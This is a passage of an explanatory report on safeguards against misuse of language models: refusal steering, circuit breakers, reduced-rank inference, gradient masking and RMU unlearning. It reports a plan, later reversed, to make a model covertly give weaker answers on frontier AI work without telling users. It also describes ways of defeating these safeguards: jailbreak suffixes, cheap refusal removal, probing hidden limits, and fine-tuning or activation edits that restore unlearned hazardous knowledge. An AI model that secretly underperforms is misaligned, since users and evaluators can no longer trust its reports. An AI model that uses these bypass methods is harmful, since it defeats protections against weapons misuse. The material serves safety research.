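An attacker can also try to hide the topic from the detector. Arditi and colleagues studied one jailbreak on the smallest Qwen model, a string of text that the attacker appends to a harmful request. The string drew the attention of important parts of the model away from the request, and the activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless prompt. A detector that reads the refusal direction would have missed this attack. Given Zhao and colleagues' finding, one that reads harmfulness might have caught it. In earlier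 work that offers some support for this, Zou and colleagues found that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, and that amplifying this representation made models refuse harmful requests more often, even under jailbreaks.

An operator with a good detector could block the request or pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity. Steering has some advantages. It needs no second model, the operator can choose how strongly to intervene, and the user may not notice.

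### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers also use directions, but build the response into the model through training. In the version Delcourt and colleagues describe, a developer trains the model so that its activations on harmful content point at right angles to where they pointed before. When the model starts to produce a dangerous answer, its internal state no longer supports the rest of the answer, and the output breaks down. The developer doesn't need a separate detector to recognise the request, because harmful content in the model's own activations triggers the response.

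Zou and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuit breakers cut harmful outputs by a factor of up to about 100 while benchmark scores held steady. Yunis and colleagues found that circuit breakers combined with ordinary fine-tuning resisted hostile prompts better than fine-tuning alone. Circuit breakers can still interrupt legitimate work and miss new kinds of harmful output.

The training takes little compute because it usually changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. This also makes the training easier to undo. Someone who has the adapter as a separate file can leave it out. If the developer has merged it into the published weights, a user can still try to reverse the training by fine-tuning the model.

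### Refusal as a ceiling

Steering a model towards refusal makes it refuse more requests but doesn't remove its knowledge. Tests by Arditi and colleagues are good evidence for this, because models that no longer refused still answered academic questions about as well as before. A system that refuses 95% of harmful prompts may therefore give the underlying model's full answer to the other 5%.

The effect also varies with the form of the question. Panickssery and colleagues derived a vector from multiple-choice answers and found that it controlled refusal in multiple-choice tests but not in longer replies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* describes a related problem on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where requiring a model to answer with a letter suppresses refusal. If an operator checks a steered model only in conversation, its ceiling may therefore fail on multiple-choice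 questions, or vice versa.

Anyone with the weights can run a copy without the vector, and can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing the refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters would cost less than $5 in computing, and their method required no examples of harmful answers. Because fine-tuning could already remove refusals, they judged that the method only slightly lowered the barrier to misusing open models.

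### Steering a model to do worse

An operator could instead make the model less competent on a subject, so that it still answers but less well. This comes closer to a capability ceiling than refusal does, but it's hard to do without side effects.

The two-dimensional example suggests one reason. Adding the vector to the harmful request at (6, 5) moves it to (9, 9), farther along the direction than any of the four requests used to compute the vector. Such a state may be unlike any that occurred in training, and the model's output can suffer in ways that have little to do with the intended effect. Arditi and colleagues compared how well models predicted ordinary text under each intervention, and their results suggest that adding a vector does more unintended damage than removing one. The small changes in their benchmark scores came from removal, so they do not show that adding a refusal vector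 does equally little damage.

Making a model's answers worse may also do little to limit a user who can check them and retry. If steering makes a model introduce an error into half the programs it writes, a programmer who tests each one has a 97% chance of getting a correct program within five independent tries. To enforce a capability ceiling, steering has to make success rare on every try, which may make the model visibly useless.

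Prompting is a simpler way to weaken a model on chosen subjects, but it can be just as crude. Delcourt and colleagues tried to restrict two small Llama 3.2 models to science and mathematics questions by instructing them to refuse everything else. The instructions either had little effect or badly damaged performance. Larger models follow instructions much better, so the result is better evidence of the need to test each model than of what prompting can do now.

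### Page 13 of the system card

When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model's cyber and biology safeguards came with a notice to the user. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic described a different treatment for requests about frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length the original passage, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small adapter, which an operator can switch on for selected requests. Anthropic estimated that the limits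 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage did not specify how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic said it restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but that ban does little to stop those most willing to break it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that the company was most worried about rivals in China.

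Critics objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected many of their objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the case that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined the model becoming "a bit dumb" when a researcher used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had aimed the limits at a much narrower set of requests, but medical researchers had no way to verify that their own requests were unaffected.

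On June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cyber and biology requests already did. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

The revised card also contains some of the only public evidence on how the hidden limits performed. Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. It reported this as a model welfare issue because the failures came with signs of distress. The launched version did not increase these signs. The prototypes show that an intervention meant to weaken help on one subject can disrupt the model's reasoning more generally, and that developers have to check for this before release.

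### The case for hiding a limit

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of why it hid the limits. According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

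The argument has some force. An attacker who sees a block knows that the last wording failed and can keep changing it until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the developer needs a wide safety margin, like the one around Fable 5's cyber classifiers. If the attacker never learns which requests set off the safeguard, the margin can be narrower and the safeguard affects fewer innocent users. When Anthropic made the change, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

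But the secrecy was only partial, because anyone who read page 13 knew the limits existed. It was also aimed at AI developers, who are unusually good at measuring model quality. A rival laboratory could submit the same engineering problem twice, once plainly and once disguised as something else, then run both sets of code and compare the results. This takes longer than watching for a notice, but such a laboratory could easily do it. A graduate student who gets a faulty training script is far less able to work out why.

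### What it costs the user

The 0.03% figure is an average, and the limits may have affected a few organisations much more. If the affected organisations had made up 0.1% of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They may well have sent more traffic than that, which would lower the share. Taking 30% as an illustration, suppose every weakened answer is visibly poor and 5% of ordinary answers are poor too. The hidden limit would then cause 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), or about 90%, of the poor answers such an organisation receives, compared with less than 1% across all customers. Since customers could not tell whether they were affected, anyone working on machine learning had some reason to distrust bad answers, and perhaps good ones too.

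Visible fallback avoids this. The user can switch to another model, contest a mistaken block or ask for vetted access. Fallback also makes the ceiling easier to measure, because anybody can test Opus 4.8 directly, whereas only Anthropic could test the weakened Fable 5 knowing when the limits were active. An outside evaluator who unknowingly triggered them would have recorded a score below the underlying model's real capability (an elicitation gap) and might have attributed the low score to the model itself.

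Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made a broader objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI" and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier, as it had for other subjects. After Anthropic switched to a classifier, he credited it with quickly addressing a key concern but wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

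Other critics rejected the restriction itself, visible or not. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing programs. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while others could not. Fortune (2026) reported that he proposed the reverse, with the laboratory that has the top model agreeing not to use it for frontier work and everyone else having access. He argued that this would stop the frontier from advancing, though it would also help weaker laboratories catch up, which Anthropic said it feared.

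The commercial objection still applies after the move to visible fallback, because Anthropic still decides which of its competitors' requests are too dangerous to answer. The case for concealment is much weaker. Hiding the limits allowed a narrower filter and a faster launch, but the people Anthropic most wanted to stop were also the best placed to detect them.

### Making probes expensive

Anthropic has kept the restriction. According to its help pages, blocked requests about frontier AI development now fall back to Opus 5 with a notice, and the API labels them as a separate category. As of September 2026, Anthropic bills customers for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before any output appears, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It chose these categories because they had the lowest false-alarm rates. It still does not charge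 for cyber requests blocked at that stage.

The charge depends on the length of the prompt. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand 2,000-token probes would cost $20 in total. If each probe carried 500,000 tokens of code and earlier work, they would cost $5,000. That might discourage a hobbyist, but a company training a frontier model could easily afford it.

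## Reduced-rank inference: least-privilege language models

Steering changes a model's activations, but every request still uses all of the model's weights. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) proposed switching off part of the model's computation when a request doesn't need it. They call the result a least-privilege language model, after the security principle that is also used to limit an agent's tools. "Privilege" here means the computations that a request can reach inside the model. A spelling question might run on a much reduced version of the model, while a hard chemistry question from a vetted researcher might run on the full model. The stored weights are the same in both cases.

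The proposal has three parts. A monitor collects signals about a request, such as its wording, the user's role or the model's uncertainty about the answer. An allocator turns these signals into a whole-number privilege level *g*. An enforcer applies *g* during the forward pass, the chain of calculations that produces the next token. In Fable 5, the classifiers do the first two jobs and the fallback to Opus 4.8 does the third. The proposal runs the same model at a reduced setting instead of switching to a weaker one.

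### Rank, and a small example

Each layer of a language model multiplies its activations by large tables of numbers called matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. For example, a matrix that turns two numbers into two numbers has rank 2 if its outputs can land anywhere on a plane, and rank 1 if they all fall on a single line through the origin. A matrix of lower rank preserves fewer of the differences between its inputs.

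Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix *W* as the product of two others, *B* and *A*, and use only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{(:,i)}\,A_{(i,:)}$$

The *i*-th term is the *i*-th column of *B* times the *i*-th row of *A*. This product is a full-sized matrix of rank 1, so a sum of *g* terms has rank at most *g*. *W*(*g*) always has the same shape as *W*, so the rest of the model can stay as it is.

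Take a matrix with two terms:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At *g* = 1, only the first column and the first row count:

$$W(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At *g* = 2, the second term joins in:

$$W(2) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

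The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce (2, 2) at *g* = 1, so the output doesn't show which input was used. At *g* = 2, they produce (3, 1) and (1, 3).

Every output of *W*(*g*) is a linear combination of the first *g* columns of *B*, and *W*(*g* + 1) can also use the next column. The levels are therefore nested: as long as the rows of *A* are linearly independent, the higher level can produce every output that the lower one can. In the example, the outputs at *g* = 1 lie on the line through (1, 1), and those at *g* = 2 fill the plane that contains it. Nesting within single matrices doesn't guarantee that the whole model gets better at every task as *g* rises, and only experiments can show whether it does.

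### Making the lower levels usable

The researchers first split the trained model's matrices by singular value decomposition, a standard method that puts the directions with the largest effect first. When they cut the rank without further training, the model's ability to predict text collapsed well before the lowest settings. They therefore fine-tuned *B* and *A*. Each training step measured the model's error at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, then adjusted *B* and *A* to reduce both errors. After this, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B predicted text almost as well at most ranks as at full rank.

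The Qwen tuning used about a billion tokens of general text, far fewer than the trillions used to pretrain a modern model, so the method still counts as working without retraining. However, nobody has shown how much tuning a frontier model would need.

The allocator φ then has to solve this problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_y[r(x,y)] \ge u_0$$

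Here *r*(*x*, *y*) scores the answer *y* to request *x* between 0 and 1, and *u*₀ is the target average score. The allocator looks for the lowest average privilege that meets the target.

A capability ceiling needs a maximum for performance on dangerous tasks, but the objective sets a minimum for performance on the whole workload. If dangerous requests are rare, an allocator could give every one of them full rank and barely change the average rank it assigns.

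### Brackets, lengths and substrings

The first experiments used three synthetic tasks with ten levels of difficulty. The model had to judge whether all the brackets in a string matched, whether one string was longer than another, or whether a string contained a given sequence. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect on short bracket strings at moderate ranks, but its accuracy on long, deeply nested ones fell much sooner as the rank decreased.

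Because easy requests survive a cut, an allocator can save rank on them. Rauba and colleagues compared five rules at target accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%. Two rules always use the full or the minimum rank. A third picks the smallest single rank that met the target on a separate set of examples. The last two start at the minimum and raise the rank when the model is unsure of its answer, either one step at a time or in a single jump to the maximum. These are the results for Pythia-1B, averaged over the three targets:

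| Rule | Brackets: accuracy | Brackets: average rank | Substrings: accuracy | Substrings: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | 99% | 2,048 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always minimum | 87% | 128 | 76% | 128 |
| One calibrated rank | 91% | 469 | 92% | 597 |
| Step by step | 90% | 240 | 89% | 291 |
| Jump to full | 90% | 315 | 90% | 859 |

The minimum rank met the 80% target on brackets but missed all three targets on substrings. Raising the rank step by step used about half as much rank as the calibrated rule, but was one to three points less accurate and required running the model several times on uncertain cases. The jump needs at most two runs, but on substrings it used more rank than the calibrated rule and was less accurate. That result doesn't fit the paper's statement that escalating rules consistently beat fixed ones.

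The same cut in rank also affects some models much more than others. At about 6% of full rank, Llama-3.2-1B still got at least 96% on every task, while Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 71% at comparing lengths. An auditor therefore can't tell much about what a model can do from *g* alone, and has to test each model on each class of tasks.

### Suppressing chemistry

Lowering the rank everywhere weakens the model on hard problems of every kind, much as a compute cap does. To limit one subject, Rauba and colleagues reduced the rank of selected matrices in the feedforward modules of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has three such matrices in every block. Lowering the rank of one matrix at a time usually made no measurable difference, but in a few places it affected some school and university subjects much more than others.

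A search procedure then combined up to nine of these cuts. It rewarded low scores on the target subject and high scores on the rest, and heavily penalized drops of more than one percentage point in any other subject. It found settings that lowered accuracy in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, while leaving the other subjects nearly unchanged.

That result is promising, but the model was very small and had no expert chemistry knowledge to lose. The search could also score up to about 2,000 combinations and keep the best, so some of the apparent precision may be luck. Testing on new questions would show how much. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, and nobody tried to recover the chemistry knowledge.

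### Does it remove the ability?

Rauba and colleagues argue that lowering the rank removes the computation behind an ability, whereas filters and refusals only deny access to it. To test this, they told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket task and write a poem about the moon instead, then trained a probe to find the right answer from the activations of the model's last layer. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's own answers were near chance, but the probe recovered the correct one almost as often as the model gave it with an ordinary prompt. At ranks of 64 and below, both the probe and the model with an ordinary prompt did little better than guessing.

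So a severe enough cut removes the ability itself, not just the model's expression of it. But the lowest rank in the allocation experiments with Pythia-1B was 128, twice as high as in that cut, and the model still got 87% of the bracket questions right. The proof of lost ability therefore comes from settings that none of the tested allocators used. It also comes from a cut across the whole model, while the chemistry result came from a few local cuts. The researchers acknowledge that computation may not be confined to one place, so reducing one layer might not remove an ability entirely. A transformer also passes each layer's input onward alongside its output, so a distinction that one matrix loses can still reach later layers.

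The paper is inconsistent about whether a user could recover a suppressed ability. One passage says that repeated querying or searching for better prompts cannot do this unless the allocator grants more privilege. Another says that suppressed abilities "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning". The second claim is safer to assume. No prompt can reactivate the missing terms while *g* is fixed, but a user might supply the missing facts or break a hard problem into easy ones, which the reduced model handles well.

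Under the definitions of Siddiqui and colleagues, this is suppression, because the operator can restore the ability at any time by raising *g*. Anyone who steals the full weights can do the same. A developer could instead publish only the first *g* columns and rows to withhold the remaining terms from users, though further training might restore their function.

### When the allocator is wrong

An attacker can bypass the reduced model by getting the allocator to grant full rank, which gives them access to the underlying model. If a request fails, they can reword it and try again.

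A user wouldn't need deception to get a higher rank from the escalating rules in the experiments. These rules raise the rank when the model's uncertainty is high, and a difficult question about nerve agents is likely to produce high uncertainty in a reduced model. An allocator meant for safety would have to keep *g* low on dangerous subjects, however hard the question. Like conditional steering, it would need a detector that recognises the subject, and the allocators in the paper had only the prompt as input.

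Setting *g* by account would avoid much of this. A member of the public would get the reduced chemistry setting on every request, and a vetted laboratory would get the full model, so rewording a request could not change the level. Attackers would target the vetting process instead. Evaluators could also test the reduced setting directly, as they can test Opus 4.8. But users can't see *g*, and the paper warns that operators could use the mechanism for opaque censorship or discriminatory access. It calls for transparency, which Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 lacked.

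### Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

With rank reduction, a developer has to search a finished model for the parts that matter most for chemistry, but a developer who is still training the model can decide where it stores that knowledge. During training, the model's error on each text produces gradients, which indicate how to adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked some of these adjustments depending on the text, so that texts on one subject mainly changed a reserved region of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards.

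In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 virology-related terms, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small region in the first eight layers. Deleting that region initially harmed the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as on virology text. The model then received brief repair training on ordinary text and some retraining on two virology samples. On geometric average, it then gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before the deletion on virology text and 3% less on ordinary text.

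Selective gradient masking is a stricter version. Text on the target subject can update only the reserved weights, and the model trains on some other text with those weights set to zero. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used it to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Retraining the model to the normal level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for a model trained without the articles on biology and neighbouring subjects, and seven times the 13 million needed after RMU, a common unlearning method. The masking reduced general performance by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would.

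Masking also works when some labels are missing, because unlabelled text on the subject tends to adjust the reserved weights anyway. In a smaller bilingual model, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run produced five versions with different abilities, using a fifth of the compute of five separately filtered runs. When half the labels were missing, the model without its modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. An operator can also turn a module up gradually, which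 restores the ability without changing general performance. This is close to what *g* is meant to do, but with the knowledge already sorted into modules. Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

These methods can't help a company whose model is already deployed, because they keep knowledge out of the general weights while the model first learns it. In an ordinary model, that knowledge has already spread through those weights. Other kinds of modular switching have the same limitation. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a model that switches between public and private abilities when the operator rearranges some of its parameters. This works if pretraining prepared the model for it, but rearranging even a small fraction of an ordinary model's parameters severely damages the model.

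In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move the knowledge afterwards. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They added new experts, trained them to take over the hazardous material and then deleted them. Gradient masking alone only lowered Intern-S2's score on the biology questions of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, from 83.4% to 68.4%. Guessing would score 25%. On Qwen3.5, the full relocation method lowered the score from 83.2% to 62.9%, and a light round of RMU then lowered it to 32.4%.

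After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the Qwen3.5 score was still only 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But for the 42.8% result, the developer restored the hazardous experts during fine-tuning to absorb what the model learned, then removed them again. An outsider could only fine-tune the public version, which lacks those experts. When the researchers did this, the score rose to 63.0%. The training data for that run left out the life sciences, so someone who chose biology texts would probably recover more.

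## Unlearning: removing hazardous knowledge with RMU

Reduced-rank inference leaves hazardous knowledge in the stored weights. Unlearning aims to remove it, so that no one can recover it by jailbreaking the model or stealing the weights. Most research on whether unlearning works uses the WMDP benchmark and the RMU method, which were released together in 2024.

### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of dangerous knowledge designed to avoid teaching anything dangerous. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions about material close to the hazard, such as an earlier step towards it, a neighbouring topic or a single component. At least two experts from different organisations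 checked each question.

The benchmark is a useful proxy only if it tracks the real hazard. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions that had been removed from the benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

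$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

A score of 63.7% then corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers, and a score of 31.2% to knowing about 8%. These estimates are too high if the model can guess better than chance. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so a score in the thirties or low forties may come entirely from test-taking habits.

### The two-part loss

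RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is a brief round of fine-tuning. The developer collects a forget set of texts about the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary texts. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and adjusted the weights of another copy to make a loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. The loss has two parts:

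$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

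Here *x* is a text, |*x*| is its length in tokens and *t* is one of its tokens. *M*new(*t*) is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model being adjusted, and *M*old(*t*) is the same list in the frozen original. *u* is a random vector of length one, which the developer draws once and never changes. *c* sets how far along *u* the activations should go, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets.

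Suppose each token has two activations, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a text about pathogens has activations (1, 2). Their squared distance from the target is 5² + 6² = 61, and training reduces the loss by moving them toward the target. Meanwhile, the activations of a token in an ordinary text have drifted from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1). The squared distance is only 0.25, but with α at 100 it adds 25 to the loss, so training also moves these activations back toward (2, 1).

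The target carries no information about the text and is far from the normal activations. Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing such large activations, so the model can no longer use its knowledge. It often answers hazardous questions with gibberish. RMU needs to change only three neighbouring layers, so it takes little compute.

The direction *u* does not have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with one associated with truthfulness and ran RMU on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. The models still unlearned, and their scores on TruthfulQA rose. A developer could welcome that side effect, but it also shows that an unlearning edit can change unrelated behaviour, so testing should cover more than lost knowledge.

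### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. MMLU, the broad academic test, measured what the models kept.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

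RMU removed 79% to 89% of each model's score above chance and lowered MMLU by one or two points. Earlier methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, for example, left the biology score at 59.5% while cutting MMLU to 44.7%.

The MMLU average does not reflect the damage to some subjects close to the target. The edited Zephyr-7B also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which a nursing student or a network administrator might need. Li and colleagues were unsure that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to general ability, so they did not try it.

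Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge the model might still hold but not express. Probes trained on the edited model's activations did barely better than guessing, and an automated search for jailbreak text failed. This was good evidence of removal by the standards of the time, and they wrote that an unlearned model would lack the knowledge to help an attacker even after a jailbreak.

The RMU paper excludes fine-tuning from its threat model. A company that serves a closed model can run RMU again after any customer fine-tunes it and before anyone uses the result. The paper leaves relearning in models with published weights to later research.

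### Ten examples of general biology

Within months, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the edited Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published. The model scored 29.9% on the biology questions, against 64.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on ten examples from general biology papers, chosen to exclude the hazardous topics, it scored 61.6%, and its MMLU score changed by less than two points. Fine-tuning on a thousand such examples fully restored the original biology score.

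The researchers ran the same attacks on two other edited versions of Zephyr-7B. One used NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely. The other used DPO, a common training method, to make the model refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. The table gives scores on the biology questions.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
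| Fine-tuning on ten general biology examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Disabling a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Every attack here weakened RMU's protection more than refusal training's, although RMU was meant to hold up better. Part of the apparent resistance of the other two methods may be general damage to the model, since NPO had lowered MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1% and refusal training had lowered it to 49.7%. Still, the results give no reason to think that RMU protects published weights better than ordinary refusal training does.

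All four attacks used access to the weights, if only to find the text that goes before the question, so a customer with only a chat window is in a weaker position. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods using only reworded and translated prompts. RMU's score stayed near 30%, while one type of prompt raised the score of another method, ELM, from near 30% to 57.3%. A patient attacker might do better against RMU than these simple prompts did, but the evidence against it comes mainly from people with access to the weights.

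### Hidden knowledge or new lessons

Łucki and colleagues concluded that RMU mostly hides knowledge. They reasoned that learning a subject from scratch takes a lot of text, so a model that regains the knowledge from ten examples must still have had it.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new material, so recovering knowledge this way does not always show that unlearning failed. A model fine-tuned on virology papers may answer virology questions because it has learned them again, as any model would. This is a serious objection to experiments that fine-tune on the forget set itself. It is much weaker against fine-tuning on the ten general examples, and it does not apply when the attacker only removes one direction per layer, because that attack changes no weights and so involves no training.

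Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to settle the matter. They began with a strict definition. Let θ be the trained weights, *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning and *Y* the answer to a question. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training texts would have given that year, and the trained weights would have been slightly different. After complete removal of this fact, nobody could tell from the weights which year was right.

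Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with held-out facts. They took a set of facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the dates of a treaty and a volcanic eruption, and split it into a large part *T* and a small part *V*. The developer unlearns both. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on *T* and tests it on *V*. Training on *T* cannot teach *V*, so if the model answers the questions in *V*, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

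They ran this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in *T* and 157 in *V*, and compared RMU with two other methods. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by at most 5%. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same training:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model, after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model, after training on } T}$$

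For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. These included dates of twentieth-century events, answers to general academic questions, and answers to a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model with none of the knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original's margin over chance. Even after accounting for guessing, most of the knowledge was still there.

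The test depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen these facts got at most 31.2% on *V* after training on *T*. They then taught a model all the birth years, made it unlearn them and attacked it. After RMU the recovery rate was again high, although *T* could have taught the model almost nothing about *V*. This is the clearest evidence that RMU hides facts, and it also rules out the longest-answer habit as an explanation, since every option is a year.

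The other two methods did better on the birthdays, with recovery rates below 35%, but failed on facts from pretraining. Knowledge that a model learns in a late round of fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to remove. Many unlearning studies teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so their results may make unlearning look more robust than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

A low recovery rate would not prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different place, uncovering *T* might leave *V* hidden. The test can show that unlearning failed, but passing it means only that one good attack did not work.

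Newer models have not escaped the problem, as Jin and colleagues' results for RMU on Qwen3.5 showed.

### Distilling the edited model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's outputs is enough to remove an ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model can therefore keep a hidden ability while behaving almost exactly like a model that never had it, so tests of outputs alone can miss the ability.

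A network with fresh random weights that was trained to copy the same oracle had no such advantage and learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The new network learns only from the oracle's answers, so it cannot acquire knowledge that never appears in them. The developer can therefore run an ordinary unlearning method first and then distil the edited model into a new one. This made models much harder to retrain in both the language and arithmetic tests.

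Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. They mixed its weights θ with random noise *N* and then trained it to copy the edited model again:

$$\theta' = (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\beta N$$

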